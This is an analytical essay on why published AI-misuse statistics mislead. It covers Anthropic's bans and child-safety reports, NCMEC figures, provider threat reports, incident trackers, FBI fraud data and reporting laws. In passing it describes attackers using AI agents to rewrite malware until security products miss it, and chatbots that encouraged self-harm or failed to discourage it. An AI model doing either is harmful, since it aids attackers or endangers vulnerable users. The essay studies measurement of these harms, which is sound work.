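Anthropic's child-safety figures show how misleading it can be to guess how much a new detector contributed to a rise in reports. Anthropic says it reported 421 pieces of content to the US child-protection hotline in the second half of 2024 and 613 in the following half-year. At that time it relied on hash matching, which compares the digital fingerprint of an uploaded file with those of known abuse images. By the next edition of the figures, Anthropic had added classifiers that can recognise new images, and the number had risen to 5,005. A reader might naturally credit the classifiers with most of this eightfold rise.

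For the first half of 2026, Anthropic split the total by method for the first time. Of 15,079 reports, 12,614 came from hash matching, 2,018 from the classifier for new images and 193 from other cases such as grooming. These parts fall 254 short of the total. The classifier produced about 13% of the reports. If its share was similar in the previous half-year, it accounted for fewer than 700 of the 5,005 pieces of content, and most of the increase came from hash matching, the older method. Users may have uploaded more known images, the hash databases may have grown, or Anthropic may have scanned more of its products.

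Anthropic also switched from counting pieces of content to counting reports in 2026. OpenAI publishes both counts, and both rose 69% between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, from 75,027 to 126,597 reports and from 74,559 to 126,226 pieces of content. Anthropic's switch would also make little difference if it sends about one piece of content per report, but it hasn't published the figures that would confirm this.

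Neither unit is a count of people. OpenAI may file several reports about the same user or file, and its total includes follow-up reports on the worst cases, so a single persistent uploader can add dozens of reports.

### What successful appeals can show

Appeals are the only public evidence of how often Anthropic bans people by mistake, but a low success rate could mean either that Anthropic rejects valid appeals or that nearly all the bans were justified. *离谱，Claude半年封杀1140万账号！申诉后仅4.2万翻案* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, noted that only about one appeal in ten succeeded. It concluded that appealing was nearly pointless and that Anthropic would rather ban ten thousand people wrongly than let one offender through. The article assumed that most of the people who appealed were genuine heavy users, which the figures don't show, and it used bans from January to June to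 explain a wave of complaints in the autumn.

Calculating the false positive rate requires the number of innocent accounts banned and the number of innocent accounts in use, and Anthropic publishes neither. Anthropic reversed 0.37% of its bans on appeal. That would equal the share of bans that were wrong only if every wrongly banned person had appealed and every appeal had been decided correctly, but nobody appealed 11 million of the bans.

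Manski's approach puts bounds on the number of wrong bans. If Anthropic judged every appeal correctly, and we assume nothing about the 11 million bans that nobody appealed, between 42,000 and 11.04 million bans were wrong. If we also assume that the unappealed bans were no more likely to be wrong than the appealed ones, at most 10.6% of all bans were wrong, or about 1.2 million.

That assumption is reasonable but not certain. An innocent customer who relies on Claude for work has a strong reason to appeal, while a scammer with a thousand accounts will usually open more instead. But an innocent person who loses a free account may not bother to appeal. Reviewers also make mistakes. If they recognised only half of the wrongful bans that were appealed, the limit would double to 2.4 million.

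If 2.4 million of the bans were mistakes, 9 million would still be correct, about six times the total for the previous half-year. So more mistakes can't be the main reason for the rise unless people who didn't appeal were much more likely to be innocent than those who did. Mistakes probably did become more common, since the share of appeals that succeeded tripled while the share of bans that people appealed hardly changed. But Anthropic may instead have become more willing to restore accounts. It could settle the question by rechecking a random sample of old bans under its current standards.

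### A share of revenue

Anthropic's stock-market filing comes closest to giving a rate. It estimates that customers who broke the company's rules brought in 5% to 7% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or about $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion of the $33.2 billion total. The estimate covers what they paid before Anthropic limited or ended their access.

Unlike the count of bans, this estimate has a denominator. But it includes only customers Anthropic identified, so the true share is probably higher. The company warned that the estimate could change as better monitoring uncovers activity it had missed. It is also a poor measure of how many users break the rules, since a few large customers could account for most of the money and millions of banned free accounts for none of it. The estimate also counts breaches of commercial terms, so it is more useful to an investor worried about lost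 sales than to someone worried about malware.

### A study of 832 banned accounts

In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) examined 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026 to see how the misuse itself was changing. They summarised what each account had done and matched it to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. They then gave each account a score from 0 to 100 that combined how threatening the user seemed, how much Claude had contributed and how much harm had resulted or could have. The share of accounts scoring medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second.

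The 23-point rise is too large to be explained by chance, since its margin of error is about 7 points if about half of the accounts fell in each period. The way the accounts were selected is a much bigger problem. Guru and colleagues chose them because Anthropic knew enough about their activities to identify the techniques. The 832 accounts were a small part of those banned for cyber misuse, and their number is less than 0.06% of all the accounts Anthropic banned in the second half of 2025 alone.

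Suppose 20% of all malicious cyber accounts were medium-risk or higher throughout the year. The study would find 33% in the first period if it were twice as likely to include those accounts as low-risk ones, and 56% in the second if it were five times as likely. For any constant true share, a 2.5-fold rise in the relative chance of including a higher-risk account would by itself produce the whole increase. Investigators could have caused such a rise by getting better at tracing complicated attacks or spending more of their time on them.

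Guru and colleagues acknowledged that better threat detection may have contributed. They also pointed to changes in what the accounts did. Searching for user accounts inside a victim's network became 8.9% more common and automated data theft 6.2% more common, while developing malware and other tools became 12% less common. These changes fit a real shift towards live attacks, but they come from the same 832 accounts, so any bias in how the accounts were selected could also have distorted these figures.

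The scoring could have changed too. Scores depend partly on Anthropic's safety classifiers, so a better classifier could raise a score even if the user did nothing differently. A more capable version of Claude could also raise scores, because they include the model's contribution. In that case the danger would have grown without any change in who was misusing Claude.

Guru and colleagues also concluded that the number of attackers using AI is growing. That may well be true, but a set of accounts chosen for their detailed records can't show it, and they don't say how many of the 832 accounts fell in each period. They could test whether risk rose by looking only at accounts found by a detector that stayed the same all year and scoring them with the same version of the classifiers.

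### Reports to the US child-protection hotline

US technology companies must report suspected child sexual abuse material to the CyberTipline, which is run by the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC). NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* counts 4,700 reports linked to generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. Many people took the 22-fold rise from 2024 to 2025 as a measure of how fast abuse images made with AI were spreading.

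Amazon filed 1.1 million of the reports for 2025. According to a Bloomberg investigation, carried by The Star as *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material*, they came from scans of AI training data that Amazon had collected from outside sources, including the public web. A hash-matching program checked the files against known abuse images of real children, and Amazon told Bloomberg that none of its reports concerned AI-generated material. Amazon had set the program to accept loose matches to avoid missing anything, which produced a high percentage of false positives.

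These reports aren't evidence of how people use AI, because no user had asked a model for anything. Some of the files were real abuse images, which Amazon was right to remove, and others weren't abuse images.

They ended up in the AI total because the reporting form had a single checkbox labelled "Generative AI". Riana Pfefferkorn, who had interviewed AI companies and NCMEC about such reports, explained the problem in a January 2026 open letter, *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*. One company might tick the box for an AI-generated image, another for a written request that produced no image, and another for an old photograph uploaded to a chatbot. Amazon ticked it for photographs in training data. Companies could explain what they meant in a text box, but didn't have to.

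The misunderstanding spread in July 2025, when the New York Times reported that NCMEC had received 485,000 AI-related reports in six months, under a headline about AI-generated images of child sexual abuse flooding the internet. Amazon had filed 380,000 of those reports, or 78%. The jump in reports from Amazon's AI division, from an average of 84 a day in 2024 to over 2,000, was a warning sign. A press release for a US Senate bill later cited the article as evidence that AI-generated material was spreading at an alarming rate.

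Pfefferkorn asked NCMEC to correct the public record and to let companies state exactly what part AI had played. NCMEC replied that it was in the early stages of a multi-year project to allow more detailed reports, but that companies decide almost entirely what to include, so the quality of reports would still depend on their answers. Amazon's reports had contained neither the files nor their digital fingerprints, and NCMEC had learned about the false positives only a week earlier. This is a fair defence of the form, but it doesn't explain why NCMEC had publicly called the increase alarming without adding that most of it came from one company whose reports contained almost no detail.

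NCMEC has since published a breakdown of the reports for 2025:

| What the report concerned | Reports |
|---|---|
| Amazon's reports, with no information that investigators could use | 1.1 million |
| Abuse images that companies said they found in training data | over 12,000 |
| Users making or possessing AI-generated abuse images | over 7,000 |
| Users trying to make them by uploading a file and writing a prompt | over 30,000 |
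| Users engaging with or altering an abuse file with AI, no written prompt included | over 145,000 |
| Other uses, such as exploitation through chat | over 3,000 |
| Some link to AI, but too little detail to say what | over 133,000 |

Without Amazon, about 400,000 reports remain, six times the 2024 total. The increase among other companies may have been larger, because the 2024 total probably includes some of Amazon's reports. Amazon's AI division filed 30,759 reports that year. If it ticked the box on all of them, other companies' reports rose from about 36,000 to 400,000, or 11-fold.

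Pfefferkorn's conclusion now looks too reassuring. Before NCMEC published its breakdown, she wrote that there had never been a massive increase in AI-generated abuse material and that reports of it were very low in volume. The 7,000 reports of people making or possessing such images support her claim about volume. But if attempts count, there could be between about 37,000 and about 315,000 reports about AI-made or AI-altered abuse images, depending on how many of the 145,000 reports without a written prompt and the 133,000 with too little detail concern such images. NCMEC gives no similar breakdown for 2024, so nobody can tell how fast any one category grew.

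A few companies also strongly influence the total. OpenAI's 75,027 reports in the first half of 2025 outnumbered the whole industry's AI-related reports for 2024. If one more provider of that size started scanning uploads, the national figure would jump again.

The Internet Watch Foundation, a British hotline, recorded a much smaller increase. It detected more than 8,000 reports of AI-generated abuse content in the first half of 2025, 14% more than a year earlier, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Launches ‘Child Safety Blueprint’ Amid Surge in AI-Generated Abuse*. Amazon's scans don't distort this figure, but it doesn't measure the true trend either. If the foundation's analysts were already working at full capacity, their count would rise slowly even if the amount of material grew quickly.

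Companies ticked the checkbox on hundreds of thousands of reports with no AI-generated images, but they also left most of the AI-generated files they sent unlabelled. Between January 2023 and December 2025, NCMEC staff labelled more than 158,000 of the images and videos they received as AI-generated. The companies had labelled just over 11,000, although the form had allowed them to do so since October 2023. Even if staff agreed with all of those labels, the companies had labelled only about 7% of the files that staff recognised as AI-generated.

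Capture-recapture would require knowing how many files were labeled as AI-generated by both the company and NCMEC's staff, and NCMEC doesn't report that number. Its staff may also be more likely to label a file as AI-generated if the company has already done so, which would make the estimated total too low. As AI images get more realistic, companies and NCMEC's staff will both miss more of them.

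### Threat reports and misuse outside providers' view

Providers also publish detailed accounts of particular operations. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, describes its cases as the most notable and novel the company has found, and warns that they aren't typical misuse. OpenAI also selects which cases to publish, and Google's reports on misuse of its Gemini models concentrate on government-backed hackers and organised influence campaigns. A crude scam run by a thousand people is less likely to appear in such reports than a single novel spying operation, even if the scam does more harm.

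One well-documented case is enough to prove that a kind of misuse exists. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage group that used AI agents to check whether security products had detected its malware. If they had, the agents rewrote the malware until it went undetected. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The case shows that attackers can automate this work, which helps defenders prepare, but it doesn't show whether a few groups or hundreds are doing it.

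Anthropic says that autonomous attacks have spread to every class of attacker it investigated. Its cases include state spies, criminals and politically motivated individuals, so they support the claim that many kinds of attackers use this method. They can't show what share of each class does. If investigators look for the newest methods, those methods will appear in most of their cases even when few attackers use them.

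Finding no cases is even weaker evidence of how much misuse occurs. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its more capable Fable and Mythos models, which have additional safeguards. The safeguards may have prevented it, or attackers may have evaded detection.

Even when a provider uncovers an operation, it may see only part of it. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of ChatGPT accounts, probably based in China, that produced comments and cartoons about data centres, tariffs and American technology. One group was connected to accounts on X that spread false claims about a leak of ChatGPT users' data. None of those X accounts appeared to have posted text written by OpenAI's models. OpenAI found them through their behaviour on X and would not have found them in its own logs.

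OpenAI thought it ironic that these operators had used an American model. It had reported earlier that China's strategy for covert online operations emphasises Chinese open-weight models running on the operators' own machines. No provider can see that use, so the operators in OpenAI's reports may be the ones who ignored the strategy.

Changes in which models people use can also create false trends. Suppose 600 influence operators use a hosted service that catches 20% of them each year, and another 400 run open-weight models privately. The provider catches 120 in the first year. If 300 of the 600 then switch to private models, the provider catches 60 the next year and could accurately announce that operations on its service had halved, even though there would still be 1,000 operators in total.

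Adding up several providers' counts causes the opposite error, because an operator who uses three services can be counted three times. A tip from WhatsApp led OpenAI to a scam network, so some of their cases overlap, but this doesn't show how many. The total can therefore exceed the number of operators caught and still be far below the number of all operators.

Some misuse is also attributed to customers who didn't commit it. Anthropic describes attackers who stole a company's key to an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The provider could see those requests, but they came from the paying customer's account. If the provider blocked that account, its count of bans would rise by one, but the banned customer would be one of the attackers' victims.

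### Disclosures that would make the figures interpretable

Providers could answer many of these questions with information they already hold. For Anthropic's bans, the most useful additions would be:

| Disclosure | What readers could then work out |
|---|---|
| Accounts in use and accounts opened in each period | Whether bans grew faster than use |
| Bans by reason, with regional bans separate | How many bans involved fraud, malware or other harmful use |
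| An estimate of the people or networks behind the bans | How much of the rise came from replacement accounts |
| Bans by detector, with the dates of major changes | Whether counts jumped when detection changed |
| A recheck of randomly chosen bans, including ones nobody appealed | What share of bans were mistakes |
| A random sample of accounts that no detector flagged | How much misuse the detectors missed |

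Splitting the 11.4 million bans by reason would probably help most for the least effort, because Anthropic must already know which rule each account broke. Rechecking bans would also take little work. If reviewers rechecked 1,000 random bans and found that 5% were wrong, the margin of error would be about 1.4 percentage points, which is far more informative than a range of 0.37% to 10.6% based on a guess about people who didn't appeal. Sampling unflagged accounts takes more work and raises the privacy problems of any random audit, but it is the only one of these steps that could produce a rate like those Meta and YouTube publish.

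If Anthropic had published its ban count for the first half of 2026 with and without regional bans, readers would know how much of the jump came from regional bans. Anthropic could do this without explaining how it detects a disguised location. Some details would help offenders, such as exactly when a new malware classifier went live, but a provider could withhold those and still report how many bans the classifier added.

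In a threat report, a provider could state how many operations it investigated during the period, how many it confirmed, and why it chose the ones it described. Three case studies would cover most of five confirmed operations but less than 1% of five hundred. The provider could also say which cases began with a tip from another company, so that readers don't mistake shared information for independent discovery.

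NCMEC could replace its single checkbox with separate options for generated images, attempts to generate them, uploads of existing images, sexual conversations and training data. Each report should also state whether a person looked at the file. If companies leave these fields blank, NCMEC can publish how many incomplete reports each company submitted, as it has now done for Amazon.

A company that searches harder for misuse will report larger numbers than one that hardly looks, and headlines will make it seem more dangerous. Providers therefore have a reason to also publish the number of accounts in use and the effect of each new detector, so that readers can see when a count rose because the company was catching a larger share of misuse.

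## What AI incident trackers record and miss

Public incident trackers collect reports of AI harms from outside the AI companies, mostly from the news. They can include misuse that no provider detected, such as a scam run on an open-weight model, if someone wrote about it. They also list accidents, such as driverless-car crashes, so misuse makes up only part of any total. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, identifies three trackers that try to cover AI harm in general: the AI Incident Database, the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, and AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies).

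### How the trackers find events

The AI Incident Database depends on volunteers. Anyone can submit an article, court filing or social media post, and human editors decide whether it describes a new incident. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) counted 5,866 submissions, 4,932 of them from 123 named people. Most contributors submit articles they happen to come across, though some also search for incidents.

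The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs an automated monitor of AI incidents. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then sort the AI-related events into incidents, which caused harm; hazards, which plausibly could have; and unrelated news. The models sort about 1,000 events a day. The OECD says in one place that around 10 of these are classed as incidents or hazards, and in another that around 30 are.

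| Tracker | Who decides what goes in | Size |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Volunteers submit, editors check | 1,460 incidents (mid-2026) |
| OECD monitor | Language models classify news | 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards (mid-2026) |
| AIAAIC | Editors | 2,872 incidents together with the AI Incident Database, duplicates merged (September 2026) |

*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) merged three incident trackers and counted 9,001 separate incidents since 2016, of which 6,129 were only in the OECD monitor. The trackers rely on many of the same news stories, so capture-recapture would underestimate how many incidents all three missed.

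The AI Incident Database may grow only as fast as its small group of volunteers and editors can process incidents. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) reports just over 750 incidents as of September 2024. The database had 1,200 in October 2025 and 1,460 by mid-2026, so it grew by roughly 35 incidents a month in both periods. It would be surprising if AI harms had occurred at such a steady rate, since ChatGPT's weekly users nearly tripled during 2025.

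In November 2024 the OECD replaced the older machine-learning classifier behind its incident count with language models, and it is still reclassifying earlier events by the new method. Until it finishes, differences between counts from before and after that date partly reflect the change of classifier.

### What one entry contains

The AI Incident Database counts events. Under the *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026), editors attach all later articles, lawsuits and official findings to the original entry, and a coordinated campaign can be a single incident however many people it hurts. Since October 2026, the guide has also explicitly allowed a second entry for one event within a campaign if that event has its own date, victim or consequences. A deepfake scam with 5,000 victims could therefore count as one incident, or as two if a newspaper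 profiled one of the victims.

Repeated cases of misuse may add nothing to the count of incidents. McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022), in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, dealt with a backlog of reports that did not meet the database's criteria. The database can now record an event as a *variant* of a known incident if it involves the same system and has similar causes and harm. This keeps the database readable, but as a kind of misuse becomes more routine, each new case adds less to the count.

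The number of people an entry covers varies widely. Mengesha and colleagues had a language model read the database's entries and estimate how many cases of harm each one described. In 2022, six entries about wrongful arrests after facial-recognition errors covered six people, while in 2024 six such entries covered between 15 and 71. For investment scams that used deepfakes, entries rose from 13 in 2024 to 21 in 2025, while the upper estimate of victims rose from 1,101 to 970,166.

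In the OECD monitor, one event can become several entries. The monitor groups articles about an event for four days, and the OECD warns that articles published later are likely to appear as a separate event. A death, the family's lawsuit and the settlement may be months apart, so each could become its own entry. When Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for American cases of chatbots encouraging or failing to discourage self-harm in 2025, they found 77 entries. They removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, which left three individual cases.

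### What makes the news

Incidents can drop out at several steps before reaching a tracker, just as cases can before reaching a provider's count. Mengesha and colleagues list six steps. For example, someone must recognise that AI was involved, and the record must reach somebody who reports it. If a dramatic case has an 80% chance of passing each step and an obscure one has a 40% chance, the tracker will record 26% of the dramatic cases and 0.4% of the obscure ones, a 64-fold difference.

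Atherton and McGregor expect the database to over-represent wealthy countries, prominent companies, spectacular events and English-language reporting, and they tell researchers not to treat it as a census. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) examines 1,331 child-related incidents from the three trackers. None included a child's own account. The paper adds that slow harms, such as growing dependence on a chatbot, rarely produce an event to report.

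Driverless cars show how much a news-based tracker can miss, because US companies must report certain crashes to the road-safety regulator. The regulator recorded 537 crashes involving automated driving systems in 2024 alone. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found 75 driverless-car incidents in the AI Incident Database from July 2014 to February 2025. Most of the regulator's crashes damaged property without injuring anyone, so journalists had little reason to cover them.

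Reports also arrive late, by an average of 170 days for those 75 incidents, so a chart of recent months will tend to show a decline that later disappears. Abraham and colleagues corrected for delays, miles driven and public attention, but still judged such models inadequate for measuring risk. They recommend that expert panels use the data to place each kind of harm in one of six phases, such as "rare occurrence" or "rapid expansion", as health agencies do in an epidemic.

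Press interest also changes over time, which undermines Quetelet's assumption that a constant share of cases gets caught. Research cited in *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026) found that coverage per fatal air accident rose between 1996 and 2017 while accidents became rarer. Trout and colleagues expect growing public interest in AI to make reporters cover more incidents, but they also expect any particular kind of incident to become less newsworthy as it becomes familiar. They suspect that the second effect is much stronger, in which case a flat count of incidents could conceal growing harm.

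A tracker can also generate news. Abraham and colleagues describe a post on the AI Incident Database's blog that called deepfake fraud "a default business model". Four days later, the Guardian reported that a study had found such fraud on an industrial scale. The post was informal commentary and did not measure how common the fraud was.

A specialised catalogue has its own version of this selection. For *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) collected 602 reports about AI agents, which are systems that act through tools and accounts, and merged them into 487 records. Somebody suffered real harm in 184 of these, or 38%. But that share mostly reflects the mix of sources:

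| How the event came to light | Records | With real harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks or attempts seen in actual use | 110 | 92 |
| Failures without an attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Weaknesses that researchers or vendors disclosed | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstrations | 86 | 3 |

Kumar and colleagues say that none of their counts can be used to estimate how often agents fail or to identify the riskiest vendor, because the counts depend on what people publish. One researcher's website supplied 75 of the 336 records in the main analysis. If security researchers publish twice as many demonstrations next year, the share of records with real harm will fall even if agents are no safer. They add that their 115 duplicates can't be used to estimate how many events went undisclosed, since their sources overlapped and were not random samples. They also disclose that their employer sells security products for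 agents, which could have influenced what they collected.

### Estimating harm and exposure separately

Mengesha and colleagues use the trackers only as a starting point. Their method begins with a question that specifies who is at risk, what exposes them, which harm to count and over what period. The analyst then makes separate estimates of the harm and the exposure for two periods, using the best of four tiers of evidence:

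1. A direct count from an authoritative source, such as mandatory crash reports.
2. A combination of partial sources, with the trackers supplying a minimum for the harm.
3. A range from experts.
4. No estimate, if the experts can't agree or their range covers more than a factor of 100.

The weaker of the two estimates determines the confidence in the result. Dividing the change in harm by the change in exposure gives the change in harm per use, and the direction of the two trends determines the class:

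| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| Harm per use rising | Escalating | Concentrating |
| Harm per use falling | Mitigating | Receding |

If either trend is unknown or too small to distinguish from zero, the question cannot be classified. Driverless car crashes rose from 537 to 1,021 between 2024 and 2025, while estimated miles driven rose from 57 million to 187 million. Crashes per million miles fell from 9.4 to about 5.5, so driverless cars are in the "mitigating" class even though the number of crashes nearly doubled.

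The main case study concerns the number of conversations with American users in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. These are chatbot failures rather than user misuse, but the same method would apply to misuse. The AI Incident Database had two matching entries for 2024, describing one case each, and 12 for 2025, describing between 10,014 and 110,025 cases in total. Two of the 2025 entries accounted for nearly all of the increase. One concerned OpenAI's statement about how many users show signs of suicidal thinking, and the other concerned an assessment of harmful chatbot characters on several platforms.

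Mengesha and colleagues still said these figures pointed in the same direction as their main estimate. In their own procedure, they advise against inferring a trend from a tracker when either year has fewer than three matching entries, and 2024 had two.

The main estimate instead applies OpenAI's 0.15% figure for signs of suicidal planning, described earlier, to all chatbots. That implies about 4 million conversations with such signs in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. Mengesha and colleagues then used OpenAI's assessments of its own models to estimate how many replies were bad. The share of bad replies was 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. This gave 2.4 million harmful conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. The number of conversations with signs of suicidal planning tripled, while the number of harmful ones grew by a factor of about 1.7, so the harmful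 share fell by almost half.

The analyst allows for uncertainty by choosing a factor for each estimate. A factor of 2 means that the true value is 95% likely to be between half and double the estimate. A computer draws thousands of values from these ranges and classifies each combination. With factors of 2 for harm and 1.5 for exposure, 59% of the combinations were "mitigating", 32% were "unclassifiable" and 10% were "escalating".

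These percentages depend on factors the analysts chose by judgement, and the simulation treats harm and exposure as independent even though each harm figure is the exposure figure multiplied by the share of bad replies. Because of that link, an error in the number of users would largely cancel out. The "mitigating" result therefore depends almost entirely on whether ChatGPT's replies improved as much as OpenAI's tests indicated, and whether other companies' chatbots improved as much. OpenAI ran those tests on especially challenging conversations, so 60% is probably too high for ordinary ones.

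The method is less successful with deliberate misuse. Attackers don't disclose how often they try, and failed attempts mostly go unreported, so exposure is hard to estimate. For AI-enabled attacks on large financial firms, the best available source was a collection of breaches compiled by the telecoms company Verizon. Recorded breaches at large firms fell from 117 to 50 in a year, while breaches across the whole financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. Mengesha and colleagues attributed the fall mainly to noise and changes in who contributed data, and declined to classify the trend. They also declined to classify the trend in deepfake investment scams, although victims of those can complain to the FBI.

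### Fraud complaints to the FBI

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center collects reports from victims, so it can record cases that no journalist covered. Mengesha and colleagues report that the center received about 48,000 complaints of investment fraud in 2024 and 73,000 in 2025, with losses of $6.57 billion and $8.65 billion. The 2025 edition of its annual report was the first with a section on AI. About 4,400 of that year's investment fraud complaints mentioned AI, with losses of $632 million. The AI Incident Database had 21 entries for deepfake investment scams in the same year.

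The 4,400 complaints are about 6% of investment fraud complaints, but they leave out victims who didn't realise that AI was involved. The FBI associates AI-generated media especially with one kind of cryptocurrency scam, which accounted for 85% of investment fraud complaints in 2025. The share that involved AI could therefore be anywhere from 6% to more than 85%. If the FBI counts more AI-related complaints in 2026, that may be partly because the new section prompted victims and staff to look for signs of AI.

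Mengesha and colleagues cite research based on surveys from 2005 to 2017, which found that only 4.8% of people who lost money to mass-market fraud complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, an American consumer organisation. They multiply the 62,000 cryptocurrency complaints by 20 to suggest there were about 1.24 million victims in 2025, but warn that nobody can tell how many of the complaints involved deepfakes.

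That estimate is probably too high. The investment fraud complaints that mentioned AI had an average loss of about $144,000, far more than in a typical mass-market fraud. People are more likely to report large losses, and in the Dutch survey described earlier, every victim of the costliest burglaries told the police. If 20% of cryptocurrency scam victims complain, there were 310,000 victims.

### Why companies report so little

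Companies know most about their own failures but seldom publicise them. Allmendinger and colleagues studied 1,901 incidents involving companies that file reports with the SEC, the US markets regulator. The companies had reported only 33 of them, or 1.7%. In half of the 1,901 incidents, the company had not mentioned that type of risk in its filings before the incident or in the next one after it. Filings covered 67% of incidents in which a system failed or was attacked, but only 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation.

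Allmendinger and colleagues caution that the share may not be half for companies that the press covers less. Their sample also leaves out private companies, including OpenAI, which was linked to more incidents than any company in the sample except Google's parent, Alphabet. They counted a risk as disclosed if a filing mentioned the same broad type of risk, so companies probably warned of even fewer of the actual harms. They don't treat a missing disclosure as illegal, because companies need to disclose only what a reasonable investor would consider important.

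Companies keep quiet about AI incidents partly because they fear lawsuits. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026), who founded the AI Incident Database, explains that people suing a company can demand its internal records. A frank account of what went wrong would help engineers prevent a repeat, but it would also help the plaintiffs' lawyers. The risk grew in March 2026, when a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, with some 2,000 similar cases pending. McGregor says many companies instead collect bug reports and user complaints, which serve some of the same purposes without describing anything as harm.

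In *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, a talk at the US standards agency NIST, McGregor (2026) separated misuse from accidents and security incidents. He argued that security data is commercially easier to share because companies already work together against attackers. Companies can treat a case as a security incident when someone gets a hosted model to do something it is supposed to refuse. Reports of misuse that evades safeguards may therefore be easier to collect than reports of accidents, though this wouldn't cover misuse of open-weight models without safeguards.

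### Whether a duty to report would help

Current laws require few reports and make almost none of them public. The EU AI Act requires providers and deployers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. Providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" must report such incidents to the EU's AI Office. Mengesha and colleagues note that nobody has to combine or publish these reports, and that the definition of a serious incident leaves out many harms that most people would consider serious.

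California's SB 53 applies to a few frontier developers and covers catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control over a model. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similarly narrow. Neither requires companies to make their reports public. A romance scam written with a chatbot would fall well below these thresholds, so even full compliance would reveal little about ordinary misuse. H.R. 9333, introduced in Congress in June 2026, would define a wider range of terms, including misuse, and create a path to federal reporting.

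The best argument for mandatory reporting comes from driverless cars. The regulator's data includes hundreds of minor crashes that newspapers ignored, and dividing the number of crashes by miles driven gives a crash rate. But crash reporting has three advantages that AI misuse reporting lacks. A crash is hard for a company to overlook, the rules specify which crashes count, and companies know roughly how far their cars have driven.

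Disclosure laws also influence what firms investigate and record. Large financial firms have to disclose data breaches, and 87% to 96% of their incidents in Verizon's data were confirmed breaches. Mengesha and colleagues think this is because firms investigate thoroughly when they may have to disclose a breach, but handle other incidents internally. Anyone who took the figures literally would conclude that attacks on these firms almost always succeed.

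Even in aviation, which McGregor holds up as a model, the record is incomplete. Only 57% of 269 commercial accidents from 2018 to 2023 had a published final report, partly because some countries lacked the capacity to produce them. Pilots in Greece told researchers that fear of blame and career damage discouraged them from reporting smaller incidents. NASA, which runs a voluntary aviation reporting scheme, warns that the reports can't be used to estimate how often incidents happen. The reports are still useful for learning what goes wrong, and *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists this as one of the purposes of AI incident reports.

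Suppose 10,000 scams a year use AI. Newspapers cover 50, mostly those involving a famous person or a very large loss, while providers detect 1,000. A law requiring providers to report every scam they detected would produce a register 20 times as large as a tracker built from news coverage, with many more ordinary cases. The register would still leave out 9,000 scams, including all those run on private copies of open-weight models, and it would grow whenever detection improved. The law could also discourage providers from looking, since each scam they found would create paperwork and perhaps a lawsuit.

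Mandatory reporting would reduce the bias towards dramatic events but make the count depend on how well each provider detects misuse. That would still be an improvement, because a regulator can order a provider to measure its detection rate with seeded tests or random audits, which nobody can do for news coverage.

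## Whether the methods agree on student work and scientific papers

Student essays and scientific papers are good for comparing the methods because researchers have tried several of them on much the same behaviour. Universities and journals also keep what people submit, including work from before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Hardly anyone could have used AI to write that earlier work.

The main complication is that the rules allow much of this AI use. Students are usually allowed to ask a chatbot to explain a theory but not to hand in an essay it wrote, and the rules for uses in between vary by course. AI use is misuse only if it breaks the rules of the course or journal, but most published figures count something broader.

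### Figures for student work

For its June 2025 investigation *Revealed*, the Guardian asked 155 UK universities for data on proven cases of cheating with AI, and 131 supplied at least some. Turnitin, whose software checks essays for copied and AI-written text, reported its findings from over 200 million pieces of student work in April 2024. In a seeded test in 2023, researchers at the University of Reading submitted take-home exam answers written by OpenAI's GPT-4 under the names of 33 invented psychology students, without telling the markers.

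Other researchers surveyed students. The Higher Education Policy Institute (HEPI), a British think tank, polls UK undergraduates every year. Goodman's *Use of AI in university coursework making it almost impossible to assess* (2026) and The Decoder both report its latest results. Times Higher Education's *Majority of students deny using AI when forbidden, study finds* (2026) describes a survey of more than 6,000 students at seven UK universities. Kapoor, writing for UC Berkeley, describes the largest study so far, which Igor Chirikov and colleagues published in *Science* in May 2026. The study covered more than 95,000 students at 20 American universities and asked about cheating indirectly to make honest answers easier.

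Alex Kale and colleagues at the University of Chicago asked 338 students about their own AI use and their peers'. For *Unmasking academic cheating behavior in the artificial intelligence era*, Nguyen and Goto (2024) ran a list experiment on ChatGPT cheating among 1,386 Vietnamese students, then asked roughly a third of them directly.

| Method | Source | Data from | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
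| Disciplinary records, UK | The Guardian | 2023–24 | AI cheating that a university proved | 0.51% of students |
| Detection software | Turnitin | 2023–24 | Work with at least 20% AI-written text, allowed or not | 11% of submissions |
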